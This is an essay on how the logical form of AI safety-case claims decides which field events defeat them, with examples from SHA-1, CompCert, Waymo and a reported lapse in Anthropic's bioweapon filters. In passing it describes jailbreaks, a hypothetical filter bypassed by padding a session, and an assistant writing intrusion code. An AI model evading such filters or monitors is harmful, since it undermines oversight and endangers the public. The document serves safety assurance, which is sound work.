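# How the logical form of a safety claim determines which field events defeat it

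## What a safety claim is and how an event can defeat it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, rail, carmaking and healthcare later adopted them, and in some of these industries a regulator must approve a safety case before anyone may build or operate a plant. Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

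*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the set of systems, versions, uses and conditions the case covers. The objectives are what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough, for instance that some risk stays under a threshold. The evidence is what the developer can observe and show to others, such as test results or expert judgements, and the arguments explain why that evidence is enough to show that the objectives are met. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

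A claim is a statement in a safety case that can be true or false. Claims near the top are too broad to check directly, so the developer breaks them down until each piece is specific enough to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the claim that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk, mainly by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and it needs a side-claim that the parts leave nothing out. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to measure, and it needs a side-claim that the thing measured resembles the thing that matters.

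### An example

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI assistant to the public for one year. (The assistant and all its numbers are invented.) The top claim of the safety case is that the assistant is safe enough for this release, and the developer rests it on three others:

- (a) The assistant refuses every request in a listed class. The list includes requests for code to break into a named organisation's computers.
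- (b) Severe harm occurs in at most 1 of 10 million sessions.
- (c) The model cannot find and exploit a software flaw unaided.

For (a), testers sent 20,000 requests from the listed class and the assistant refused them all. For (b), the developer ran a trial of 40 million sessions and found no severe harm. For (c), security experts set the model to work on programs with known flaws, gave it a week of computing time on each, and never saw it break in. The step from the top claim to claims (a), (b) and (c) is a decomposition, and its side-claim is that they cover every serious way the assistant could do harm. The step from "refuses every request" to "refused 20,000 test requests" is a substitution, which holds only if the test requests are representative of what users will type.

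A field event is anything people observe in real use, or on real systems during testing, that may bear on a claim, such as a complaint, an odd line in a server log, or a break-in that investigators trace back to the assistant. A defeater is a reason to stop accepting a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, so that an event can itself be a defeater. Its example is the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the present wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. It helps to distinguish field events from defeaters, because the same event can be a decisive reason against one claim and no reason against a similar one.

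### Rebutting and undercutting

Evidence can defeat a claim in two ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the support for the claim is faulty, which leaves open whether the claim is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction in his work on reasoning that is compelling but not conclusive.

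In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) brought into safety engineering the distinction between showing that a conclusion is false and removing the reason to believe it. They used an old textbook argument: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, which is a rebuttal. If both his parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, his birthplace no longer supports the conclusion. Harry might still be British, since he could have moved to the United Kingdom and applied for citizenship, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

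An event can defeat claim (a) in either way. A user's log that shows the assistant answering a request from the listed class rebuts (a). Suppose instead the developer finds that a third of real users write in languages the testers never tried, such as Tamil. The 20,000 refusals in English are then poor evidence for a claim about every request. Claim (a) loses much of its support, though nobody has shown it to be false and the assistant may well refuse every forbidden request in those languages too.

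Goodenough and colleagues also recognise undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence, whereas undercutting defeaters cast doubt on the inference from it. For example, test results might turn out to belong to a different version of the system. Both kinds have much the same effect for someone deciding what to do after an incident, because the claim may be true but the developer can no longer show it, so "undercutting" can cover both.

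How far up does the damage go? It is tempting to think that if (c) is false, the assistant is unsafe. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain why this does not follow. Write T for the top claim. The developer's argument is then

(a ∧ b ∧ c) → T

or in words, if all three claims are true, so is T. From this and the falsity of (c), nothing follows about T. To conclude that T is false is the fallacy called denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore work with three values (true, false and unsupported) and in this situation they mark T as unsupported. The assistant might still be safe enough, perhaps because the developer's staff spot break-in attempts and shut them down, but the safety case as written no longer gives anyone grounds to believe it. And because reviewers start from the assumption that the system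 is unsafe, "unsupported" is already bad news for the developer. The case has to change, even if the assistant turns out to need no change at all.

### Three forms of claim

The three claims about the assistant differ in logical form. Claim (a) is a universal claim that every case within a stated scope is safe. Claim (b) is a rate claim that a kind of harm occurs at most a stated number of times per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. Claim (c) is a capability-absence claim that the system cannot do a certain thing. The AI literature calls this an inability claim.

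| Claim | Form | Notation | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Universal | ∀x ∈ S: safe(x) | One x in the scope S that is not safe |
| (b) | Rate | λ ≤ λ₀, with λ₀ = 1/10,000,000 per session | A true rate λ above λ₀ |
| (c) | Capability-absence | ¬∃a ∈ A(R): succeeds(a) | One attempt within the resources R that succeeds |

In the last row, A(R) is the set of all attempts that somebody could make with resources R, such as a given amount of time, money and computing power. Claim (c) is a universal claim, since "no attempt succeeds" means the same as "every attempt fails". But it ranges over possible attempts, nearly all of which nobody will ever make, whereas (a) ranges over requests, and the developer can look through the answers to those that users have sent. A year with no known successful attempt is therefore rather weak evidence for (c), because it may only mean that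 no one tried very hard.

Rate claims are also odd because nobody observes λ directly. People observe how many sessions out of some total were harmful, and infer λ from those counts.

This matters once a report of harm comes in. Suppose that six weeks after release, a hospital reports that an intruder shut down its appointment system. A patient was severely harmed, and the police have found a chat session in which the assistant wrote the code used in the intrusion.

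The intruder made a request from the listed class and the assistant answered it. This defeats claim (a), even though the assistant refused 20,000 other requests in testing and millions since.

Claim (b) may still hold. If users had held 60 million sessions by then, a rate at the claimed limit would produce about six severe harms on average, and the developer knows of one. If the harm had occurred after only 1 million sessions, the expected number would be 0.1, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, assuming harms arise independently and at a steady rate. That should worry the developer, but events with a 10% chance do happen, and the claim could still be true.

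Whether the event defeats claim (c) depends on the details of the chat. If the intruder pasted in a description of the flaw and asked for a program to exploit it, the model had help, and (c) stands. If the model probed the hospital's login page, found the flaw and got in without any hints, (c) is false. An event of this second kind is a demonstration, a field event in which a system does something that a capability-absence claim rules out. The patient's injury is irrelevant to (c). If the model had broken into a dummy server in a laboratory and hurt nobody, (c) would be just as false, but the count for (b) would not have changed. Conversely, if the assistant recommends a fatal drug dose, that adds one severe harm to the count for (b) but has no bearing on (c).

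So a developer who chooses the form of a claim also chooses what can defeat it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a choice between two strategies. The developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk and accept lower confidence in that claim, or can claim only that harm above a certain size has at most a certain probability, and hold that weaker claim more confidently. The "1 in 10 million" in (b) is part of the claim itself, and is separate from the developer's confidence that (b) is true, which is the probability a field event changes.

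Doubt about one claim also lowers confidence in the claims that depend on it. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case in which all seven components had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. If an incident cuts confidence in one component to 80% while the other six stay at 99.3%, and the seven are independent, confidence in the whole falls to about 77%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach confidence as high as 99.3% in practice, especially for judgements about the future, but note that a case with several independent lines of support for the same claim might allow higher confidence.

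### The arguments developers use

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments for frontier AI into types, and each type leans towards certain forms of claim. In an inability argument the developer contends that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards, and this is a capability-absence claim more or less by definition. In a control argument the developer contends that the model could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it, which is a capability-absence claim about model and safeguards together and will often need rate claims as well, for example about how many attacks a monitor misses. In a trustworthiness argument the developer grants that the model could cause the harm and contends that it reliably behaves well anyway, which calls for a universal claim, or for a rate claim if the developer admits to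 occasional lapses. (A fourth type, deference, relies on the word of trusted AI advisers.)

Real safety cases combine these forms. Buhl and colleagues sketch one whose objective is a rate claim, that the chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more stays below 1 in 10 million per year. They support it with an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks a series of dangerous capabilities. Observation can't confirm the objective, because even at the limit such an event would occur on average once in 10 million years. A single mass-casualty event in the first year would be strong evidence against the objective, but lesser field events can affect it only through the capability claims. If the model demonstrates one of those capabilities, the objective becomes unsupported, which can happen long before anyone is hurt.

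### After the deployment decision

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that the people writing AI safety cases have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. They object that developers test a finished model, find nothing alarming, and present this as the argument for release. In established practice, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Aircraft are safe to fly, they point out, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and successful test flights are only part of the argument. They single out Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions and tie the safety case to a "deployment window", the period when the system is in operation.

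The criticism seems fairer for the period before release than after it. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case holds, and to revoke the certificate if evidence turns up against it. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to be a living document and developers to track risk indicators after release, which is similar to using safety performance indicators in other industries. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but find it too brief.

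It mostly lacks the step from a particular event to a particular claim. Buhl and colleagues give two examples of events that should trigger an update. One is a new jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model past its refusals, and the other is a significant enhancement of the model after release. These would affect the assistant's case differently. A jailbreak that works on a listed request immediately rebuts (a). An enhancement rebuts none of the claims but undercuts (c), because the experts tested a weaker system.

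Some defeaters can arise only once the system is in use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a safety case for a fictional robot maker that lets an AI agent write its product code. They note, among other challenges, that the agent's capabilities may grow while a claim about it is still in force, and that some of the agent's code will already be in shipped robots.

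*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describes how a developer's incident team might respond to a jailbreak posted on social media. The team consults the safety case, written when the system was released to the public, to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. One working jailbreak disproves a claim that the assistant refuses every request of that kind, but to test a claim that harmful answers are rare, the team has to count how often they occur.

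## Universal claims: one counterexample is enough, if it is in scope

One chat session was enough to defeat claim (a), that the assistant refuses every request in a listed class. The reasoning uses three statements, with S for the listed class and c for the intruder's request:

1. The assistant acts safely on every request in S: ∀x (x ∈ S → safe(x)).
2. The intruder's request was in S: c ∈ S.
3. The assistant did not act safely on it: ¬safe(c).

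Statements 1 and 2 together imply safe(c), which statement 3 contradicts. Anyone who accepts 2 and 3 must therefore reject 1, which is the claim. This argument doesn't depend on how many refusals were observed in testing, so adding more to the 20,000 would not change the conclusion.

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying universal statements. However many white swans people have seen, it does not follow that all swans are white, but one black swan shows that they aren't. He traced this asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements.

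The opposite is true of statements that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Finding one would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to see one in a particular place does not rule them out elsewhere. "Some forbidden request gets through", the negation of (a), is a statement of this kind, so the developer cannot refute it by searching and finding nothing.

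Suppose the assistant answers one listed request in 50,000. Claim (a) is then false, but the chance that the assistant refuses all 20,000 independent test requests is still e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If users then sent a million such requests in a year, it would answer about 20 of them. A clean record from representative tests suggests that failures are rare, but it can't show that they never happen. Popper went further and denied that supporting cases make a theory even probable, though safety engineers needn't accept that to reject a clean record as proof of a universal claim.

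There are two ways around the asymmetry. If the scope is a short closed list, inspectors can check every item, as when an engineer tests all twelve relief valves in a plant. Mathematicians can also prove universal statements without checking each case. Neither method helps much with (a), because nobody can list the requests users will send, and the developer has tests but no proof.

### Where the inference can be blocked

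Statement 3 may be wrong, because the police might have a forged log or a genuine log from a different company's model. Until someone checks, (a) is in doubt but not refuted.

Statement 2 may be wrong too. If the intruder named no organisation, asked for a program to test "my own server" and later used it against the hospital, his request was arguably never on the list, in which case it does not defeat (a). But a patient has still been severely harmed through a request that (a) does not cover, which casts doubt on the side-claim that the three claims leave nothing out.

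The French physicist Pierre Duhem described another way out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). An experimenter, he argued, never tests a hypothesis alone. To get from a hypothesis H to something observable, O, she needs further assumptions, about her instruments for example:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

If O fails to appear, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but she cannot tell which by logic alone. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

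In Popper's account, scientists deduce predictions from a theory with the help of other statements they already accept. In a safety case, those statements tend to be mundane, such as that the version in use is the one the testers saw, or that all traffic passes through the filter. People rarely write them down, which is part of why they fail.

### The SHA-1 collision

Sometimes none of these defenses against a counterexample is available. SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. The US government made it a standard in 1995. Programs compared SHA-1 fingerprints to check whether two files were the same, and people who signed documents digitally often signed only the fingerprint. Both uses relied on the universal claim that different files have different fingerprints.

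The claim that no two files share a fingerprint was false from the start if it covered all possible files, because there are only 2^160 fingerprints and no limit to the number of files. Engineers relied on a narrower claim, that no two files anyone would actually produce share a fingerprint. Finding a matching pair by trial and error would take around 2^80 attempts, far more than anyone could carry out.

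In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method for finding two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in only about 2^69 attempts. They did not produce such a pair, so their work undercut the claim without rebutting it, and many systems kept using SHA-1 for another twelve years. In February 2017 Marc Stevens of the CWI research institute in Amsterdam, with colleagues there and at Google, published two PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint. The search took about 2^63 attempts, which would keep a single processor busy for some 6,500 years.

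Nobody could dispute the observation, because anyone could download the two files and compute their fingerprints in a second. A software bug could not explain the result, since many independently written programs gave the same answer. The files were ordinary PDFs, so they were in scope. Developers of the WebKit browser engine soon added the pair to their code repository as a test, and the repository stopped accepting changes because the program that managed it treated them as the same file.

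The collision did not refute the related claim that nobody can make a second file to match somebody else's. Stevens and colleagues had constructed both files themselves, which is much easier, and their result gave no reason to think that anyone could match an existing file. A contract that an honest person drafted and signed in 2010 was therefore as safe from substitution as before, but one drafted by a swindler was not, because he could have prepared two versions in advance.

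### A proved compiler

CompCert illustrates Duhem's point. It is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA built it together with a machine-checked proof that, roughly, the compiled version of every valid source program behaves as the source prescribes.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for counterexamples with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, they suspected a bug in the compiler used for it. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

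Much of the effort behind Csmith went into keeping its test cases in scope. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and a program that triggers one of them has no correct output, so two compilers can disagree on it without either being wrong. Csmith therefore generates only programs with a single meaning. If two compilers disagree on one of these, the program is a counterexample to the correctness of at least one of them.

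CompCert was among the compilers that failed. One test function asked whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that can only be 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, and CompCert's code for PowerPC processors answered no. Had Csmith refuted a theorem? The statement "CompCert never produces wrong code" follows from the theorem only with the help of an assumption, that the parts of CompCert outside the proof do their job:

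(theorem ∧ unproved parts correct) → no wrong code

Yang and colleagues traced this bug and five like it to the front end, the part that first reads the program. The proof did not cover the front end, so the theorem still held, but the assumption that the front end was correct proved false. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the conversions between number types where such errors arise.

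They also found a flaw in the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can go no lower than −32,768, but the description left out this limit, and CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject out-of-range numbers. It did, so no wrong code ever ran.

In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong code from the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. CompCert was the only compiler tested with this result. The record is impressive, but a long run of passed tests does not prove a universal claim, and Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion. CompCert's correctness proof supports the universal claim within the proof's scope.

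### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a similar failure, in which a great deal of traffic never reached the safeguard, although nobody had broken it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described the company's "classifier guards", filters that read users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block material that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic exempted users with a legitimate business need after vetting them by hand. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other people had exemptions, and US government users with security clearances could use a separate product without the filters. Together, these statements amount to a universal claim that every exchange with one of Anthropic's more capable models either passes through the filters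 or comes from a vetted user.

The claim was false on the day of publication. The details below are from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the August edition of the risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many vendors had no screening that would stop even the least capable attackers Anthropic plans for. A single exchange by one such contractor would have refuted the claim.

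The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers had no record of flagged traffic, so the absence of alarms on these platforms was not evidence.

The observation is not in doubt, since Anthropic reported it itself, but whether it falls within the scope of the claim is more arguable. Anthropic had presented the February report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. In August, however, it wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and a defensive developer could have argued from this that the claim did not cover the contractors. Anthropic did not argue this, and changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

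The missing filters don't show that anyone came to harm. Harm would have required someone with access to want a weapon, get useful help from the model and then succeed in the laboratory. To look for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the humans had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad ends and nothing clearly worse. Anthropic concluded that the gap in filtering was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

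That conclusion is plausible, but the review was least thorough where an attacker could hide most easily. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The figures imply 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30. If one of the 378 had been an attacker's, the chance that staff read it was about 8%. If ten had been, the chance that they read at least one was about 57%.

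So it matters how much help an attacker would need. Most of the contractors' conversations were short, and Anthropic had argued in February that a non-expert would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would leave more traces. It said it was unsure whether a single session could be enough. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger Zvi (2026) argues that it could, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. If he is right, the short conversations are less reassuring.

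The gap also does not defeat the claim that the filters are hard to trick, because the contractors' traffic went round them. To test whether anyone can get through the filters, Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole domain. Over 100 of them a month had been trying, and in February Anthropic knew of no publicly available jailbreak of this kind since the programme began. If someone told Zvi that they had beaten the filters, he would give good odds that they had done it by going round them, as the contractors' traffic did.

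Anthropic similarly concluded that other gaps it does not know about are now more likely. That same summer, it found that some test environments it had believed sealed were connected to the internet. The gap rebuts the claim about coverage and undercuts every other claim that depends on a safeguard running wherever the company thinks it is.

### Narrowing the claim

The easiest way to repair a refuted claim is to narrow it to exclude the counterexample. This can be a dodge or a real improvement. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* explores the difference through an imaginary classroom discussion of a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the theorem, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which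 the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response is to exclude the counterexample. Another student says the hollow cube is a monster, not a true polyhedron, and changes the definition to keep it out. Lakatos called this monster-barring. But a solid shaped like a picture frame is soon found to be another counterexample, because it has no hollow inside and its sum is 0.

A more cautious student restricts the theorem to convex solids, those without dents or holes. The theorem is true of all of these, but the restriction is narrower than it needs to be. For example, an L-shaped block is not convex, but its sum is 12 − 18 + 8 = 2, as the original theorem required. She also has no explanation of why the hollow cube failed.

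Lakatos preferred to respond by going back to the proof, which begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest of the surface flat, like a rubber sheet. This works for the cube and the L-shaped block but not for the hollow cube or the picture frame. Nobody had noticed that the proof assumed the surface could be stretched flat in this way. Lakatos adds that condition to the theorem, which then covers only the solids that meet it.

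The assistant's developer could respond in any of these three ways. Suppose investigators find that the assistant's safety filter reads only the first 20,000 words of a session, and that the intruder pasted in a long manual before making his request. The developer could say that someone who does this is "manipulating the system" rather than making a request, which is monster-barring. It could restrict (a) to sessions of under 1,000 words, which is safe but excludes many sessions that the filter handles well. Or it could add the hidden condition to (a), claiming that the assistant refuses every listed request that comes within the first 20,000 words.

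Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by changing a definition or adding an ad hoc assumption, and he wanted scientific method to forbid this. A safety case has to allow some narrowing of its claims, because some were too broad to begin with. Three conditions distinguish honest narrowing from an ad hoc rescue.

The new scope has to make sense to someone who has never heard of the event, as "the first 20,000 words of a session" does. "Requests from users other than sophisticated attackers" fails this test if the only sign of sophistication is that the attack worked. The claim would then be that the assistant refuses every request except those it answers, which no event could refute. Popper's example of such a statement was that it will rain or not rain here tomorrow.

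People also have to be able to tell whether a case is in scope before they know how it turned out. The developer can count the words in a session, but it would have much more trouble checking whether a request was "made in good faith", even if everyone agreed on what the phrase meant.

Finally, the narrowed claim must still support the claim above it, and otherwise reasonable narrowings tend to fail here. "The assistant refuses every listed request in English" is clear and easy to check, but it does little to support a release to a public that also writes in Tamil. The 20,000-word version has the same weakness as long as users can hold longer sessions. The developer could end every session at 20,000 words or find another safeguard for anything past that point. Some other part of the safety case has to deal with whatever the developer cuts from the scope of (a), because it still happens.

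The surviving claim about SHA-1 does well by this standard. Cryptographers had distinguished between finding any matching pair and matching a given file long before 2017, so nobody invented the distinction to save SHA-1. The claim is enough for someone checking an old file of her own against its fingerprint, but not for someone signing a document that a stranger has drafted. Anthropic could have narrowed its claim to "every exchange outside the human feedback platforms". That would have been clear and easy to check, but it would have excluded about 50,000 poorly vetted people with unfiltered access, and the low risk rating would have had to rest on something else.

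A harder case comes from the same August report. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" attackers create novel weapons. It rewrote the threshold to cover only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company now holds that its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording mentions no particular event or model, but it is less clear how anyone would check it, since "substitute" leaves a lot to judgement. Zvi finds substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else, because a model might give dangerous help in some other way. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since rules that could never be loosened would have to be lax from the start. But he wants the bar for loosening them to be much higher, especially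 when a pending event prompts the change.

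## Rate claims: how many events it takes

Claim (b) allows for severe harm in up to 1 in 10 million sessions, so the developer can accept the hospital's report in full and still keep the claim. Even a hundred such reports would not logically contradict it.

Suppose the first ten sessions after release all end in severe harm. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10 million and the sessions were independent, the chance of this would be 10^(−70). That isn't zero, so the record doesn't contradict the claim. Popper saw this as a threat to his whole account of science, because he had made falsifiability the mark of a scientific statement and physicists routinely rely on probabilities. He pointed out that people will stop believing a coin is fair if it lands heads on every toss, but no finite run of heads contradicts the belief. Anyone who tosses a fair coin for long enough should expect such runs.

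His solution was a methodological rule that scientists decide to treat extreme improbabilities as ruled out. He defended it on the grounds of reproducibility. The molecules of a gas might by chance gather in one corner of a box, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out that she had made a mistake. If she can produce the deviation at will, she should conclude that the probability estimate is false. The rule works well for gases, which contain enormous numbers of molecules. It is less useful for severe harms, which are few and which nobody wants to reproduce.

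A developer could avoid the problem by limiting the count instead of the rate, for example by claiming at most 40 severe harms in the first 400 million sessions. A forty-first harm in those sessions would strictly refute the claim, but it could happen by bad luck even if the assistant were as safe as promised. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10 million, the chance of more than 40 harms would be about 46%.

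Statisticians' rule for small numbers rests on Cournot's principle, an idea older than Popper's. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) traces the principle's history. In its strong form, the principle is that people should treat an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, as one that will not happen. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) reverses this: if the event happens anyway, we should reject the hypothesis that made it so improbable. Ronald Fisher's significance tests work in roughly this way.

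The tester has to choose in advance which records will count against the claim. If the year's only severe harms occur in sessions 3,141,592 and 27,182,818, the chance of exactly that record is minute whatever the true rate, so its improbability is no reason to reject the claim. For an upper limit on harm, the natural choice is "this many harms or more", with the number set so that this would rarely happen if the claim were true. "Rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time, though there is no logical or mathematical reason to prefer 5% to 1% or 10%.

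### The Poisson test

The calculation starts from the expected count, m, which is the claimed limit multiplied by the exposure:

m = λ₀ × exposure

After 10 million sessions, m is 1 for claim (b). If harms arise independently and at a steady rate, the number of harms N follows the Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If the expected number of harms at the claimed limit is one (m = 1), the chances of zero, one, two and three harms are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%. The chance of three or more is therefore 8.0%, and the chance of four or more is 1.9%. At the 5% level, the tester rejects the claim after four harms but not after three. The tester uses the rate at the claimed limit because any lower rate would make four or more harms less likely.

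| Sessions | Expected harms at the limit (m) | Harms needed to reject (b) | Chance of that many at the limit | Chance of not rejecting if the true rate is three times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 4.9% | 86% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5% | 96% |
| 10 million | 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 65% |
| 60 million | 6 | 11 | 4.3% | 3% |
| 100 million | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 0.2% |

A single harm can defeat a rate claim if it occurs after few enough sessions. The hospital break-in would be enough to reject (b) if it happened in the first half-million sessions. If it happened after 60 million, the developer would need to see ten more harms before rejecting (b).

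The last column gives the chance that a developer keeps its claim when the assistant causes severe harm three times as often as claimed. At 10 million sessions, such an assistant will cause about three harms, and there is a 65% chance that the count stays at three or below and the developer keeps the false claim. This chance is higher at 1 million sessions than at 500,000 because harms come in whole numbers and the threshold rises from one to two. The 5% level limits how often a developer has to withdraw a true claim, but not how often it keeps a false one, which is the error that hurts people. Only more sessions or a lower threshold reduces that error.

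A developer who repeats the test after every report will also reject true claims more than 5% of the time, so a rule for continuous monitoring needs a different threshold.

### When nothing has happened

A clean record has its own shortcut, the rule of three. If n sessions pass without a harm, the highest rate that the test would not reject is the one for which a clean record has a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

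To support a limit of 1 in 10 million, the developer therefore needs 30 million sessions without severe harm. The trial before release had 40 million, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 13 million. This is below the limit, so the trial supports (b).

Now suppose the trial had produced one severe harm. Four would be expected if the true rate were exactly at the limit, so one would not be grounds for rejecting the claim. But the upper bound on the rate after one event is 4.74/n, or about 1 in 8.4 million here, so the trial would no longer support a limit of 1 in 10 million. Claim (b) would be unsupported but not refuted. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the record supports the claim, and a developer who reports only that the test did not reject it has not answered that question.

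Kalra and Paddock applied this sort of arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Road travel in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive some 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what they want to show. RAND warned in its press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), that even 10 million miles would be too few to support statistical conclusions. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.1, so a car no safer than a human driver would have a 90% chance of completing it without a death.

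Theirs is the best-known statement of the mileage problem, but it wasn't the first. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes an exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini points out that he and Bev Littlewood made the general argument in 1993. Their example was the claim that an airliner has at most one accident in a billion hours. The rule of three would require 3 billion hours of accident-free flight, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. They concluded that any feasible amount of flying before certification adds almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence.

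One of RAND's figures is 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of driving day and night. Derek Jones called this silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that the question was whether to allow mass operation in the first place, and a developer can't settle that with data from a mass fleet. He seems right, but Jones's numbers matter after release, when data from a large fleet can be used to test claims that were untestable on the day of release.

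### Waymo after 271 million miles

Waymo now has such a fleet, with driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports this as a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

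One more serious crash would bring Waymo's count to 4, against 58 for human drivers, and change the reduction from 95% to 93%. It would take 72 such crashes in total to reject the claim that Waymo's cars have them no more often than human drivers, and 11 to reject the much bolder claim that they have them at most a tenth as often. Newspapers will cover the next crash, perhaps with good reason, but it will barely affect either claim.

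Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths alone because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one. At the national rate, human drivers would have had fewer than three fatal accidents over the whole distance Waymo has driven. The company also says that its crash record does not establish that a car is "safe enough". The safety case is meant to establish that before release, and the crash record is used to check it afterwards.

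### Twenty runs of an AI agent

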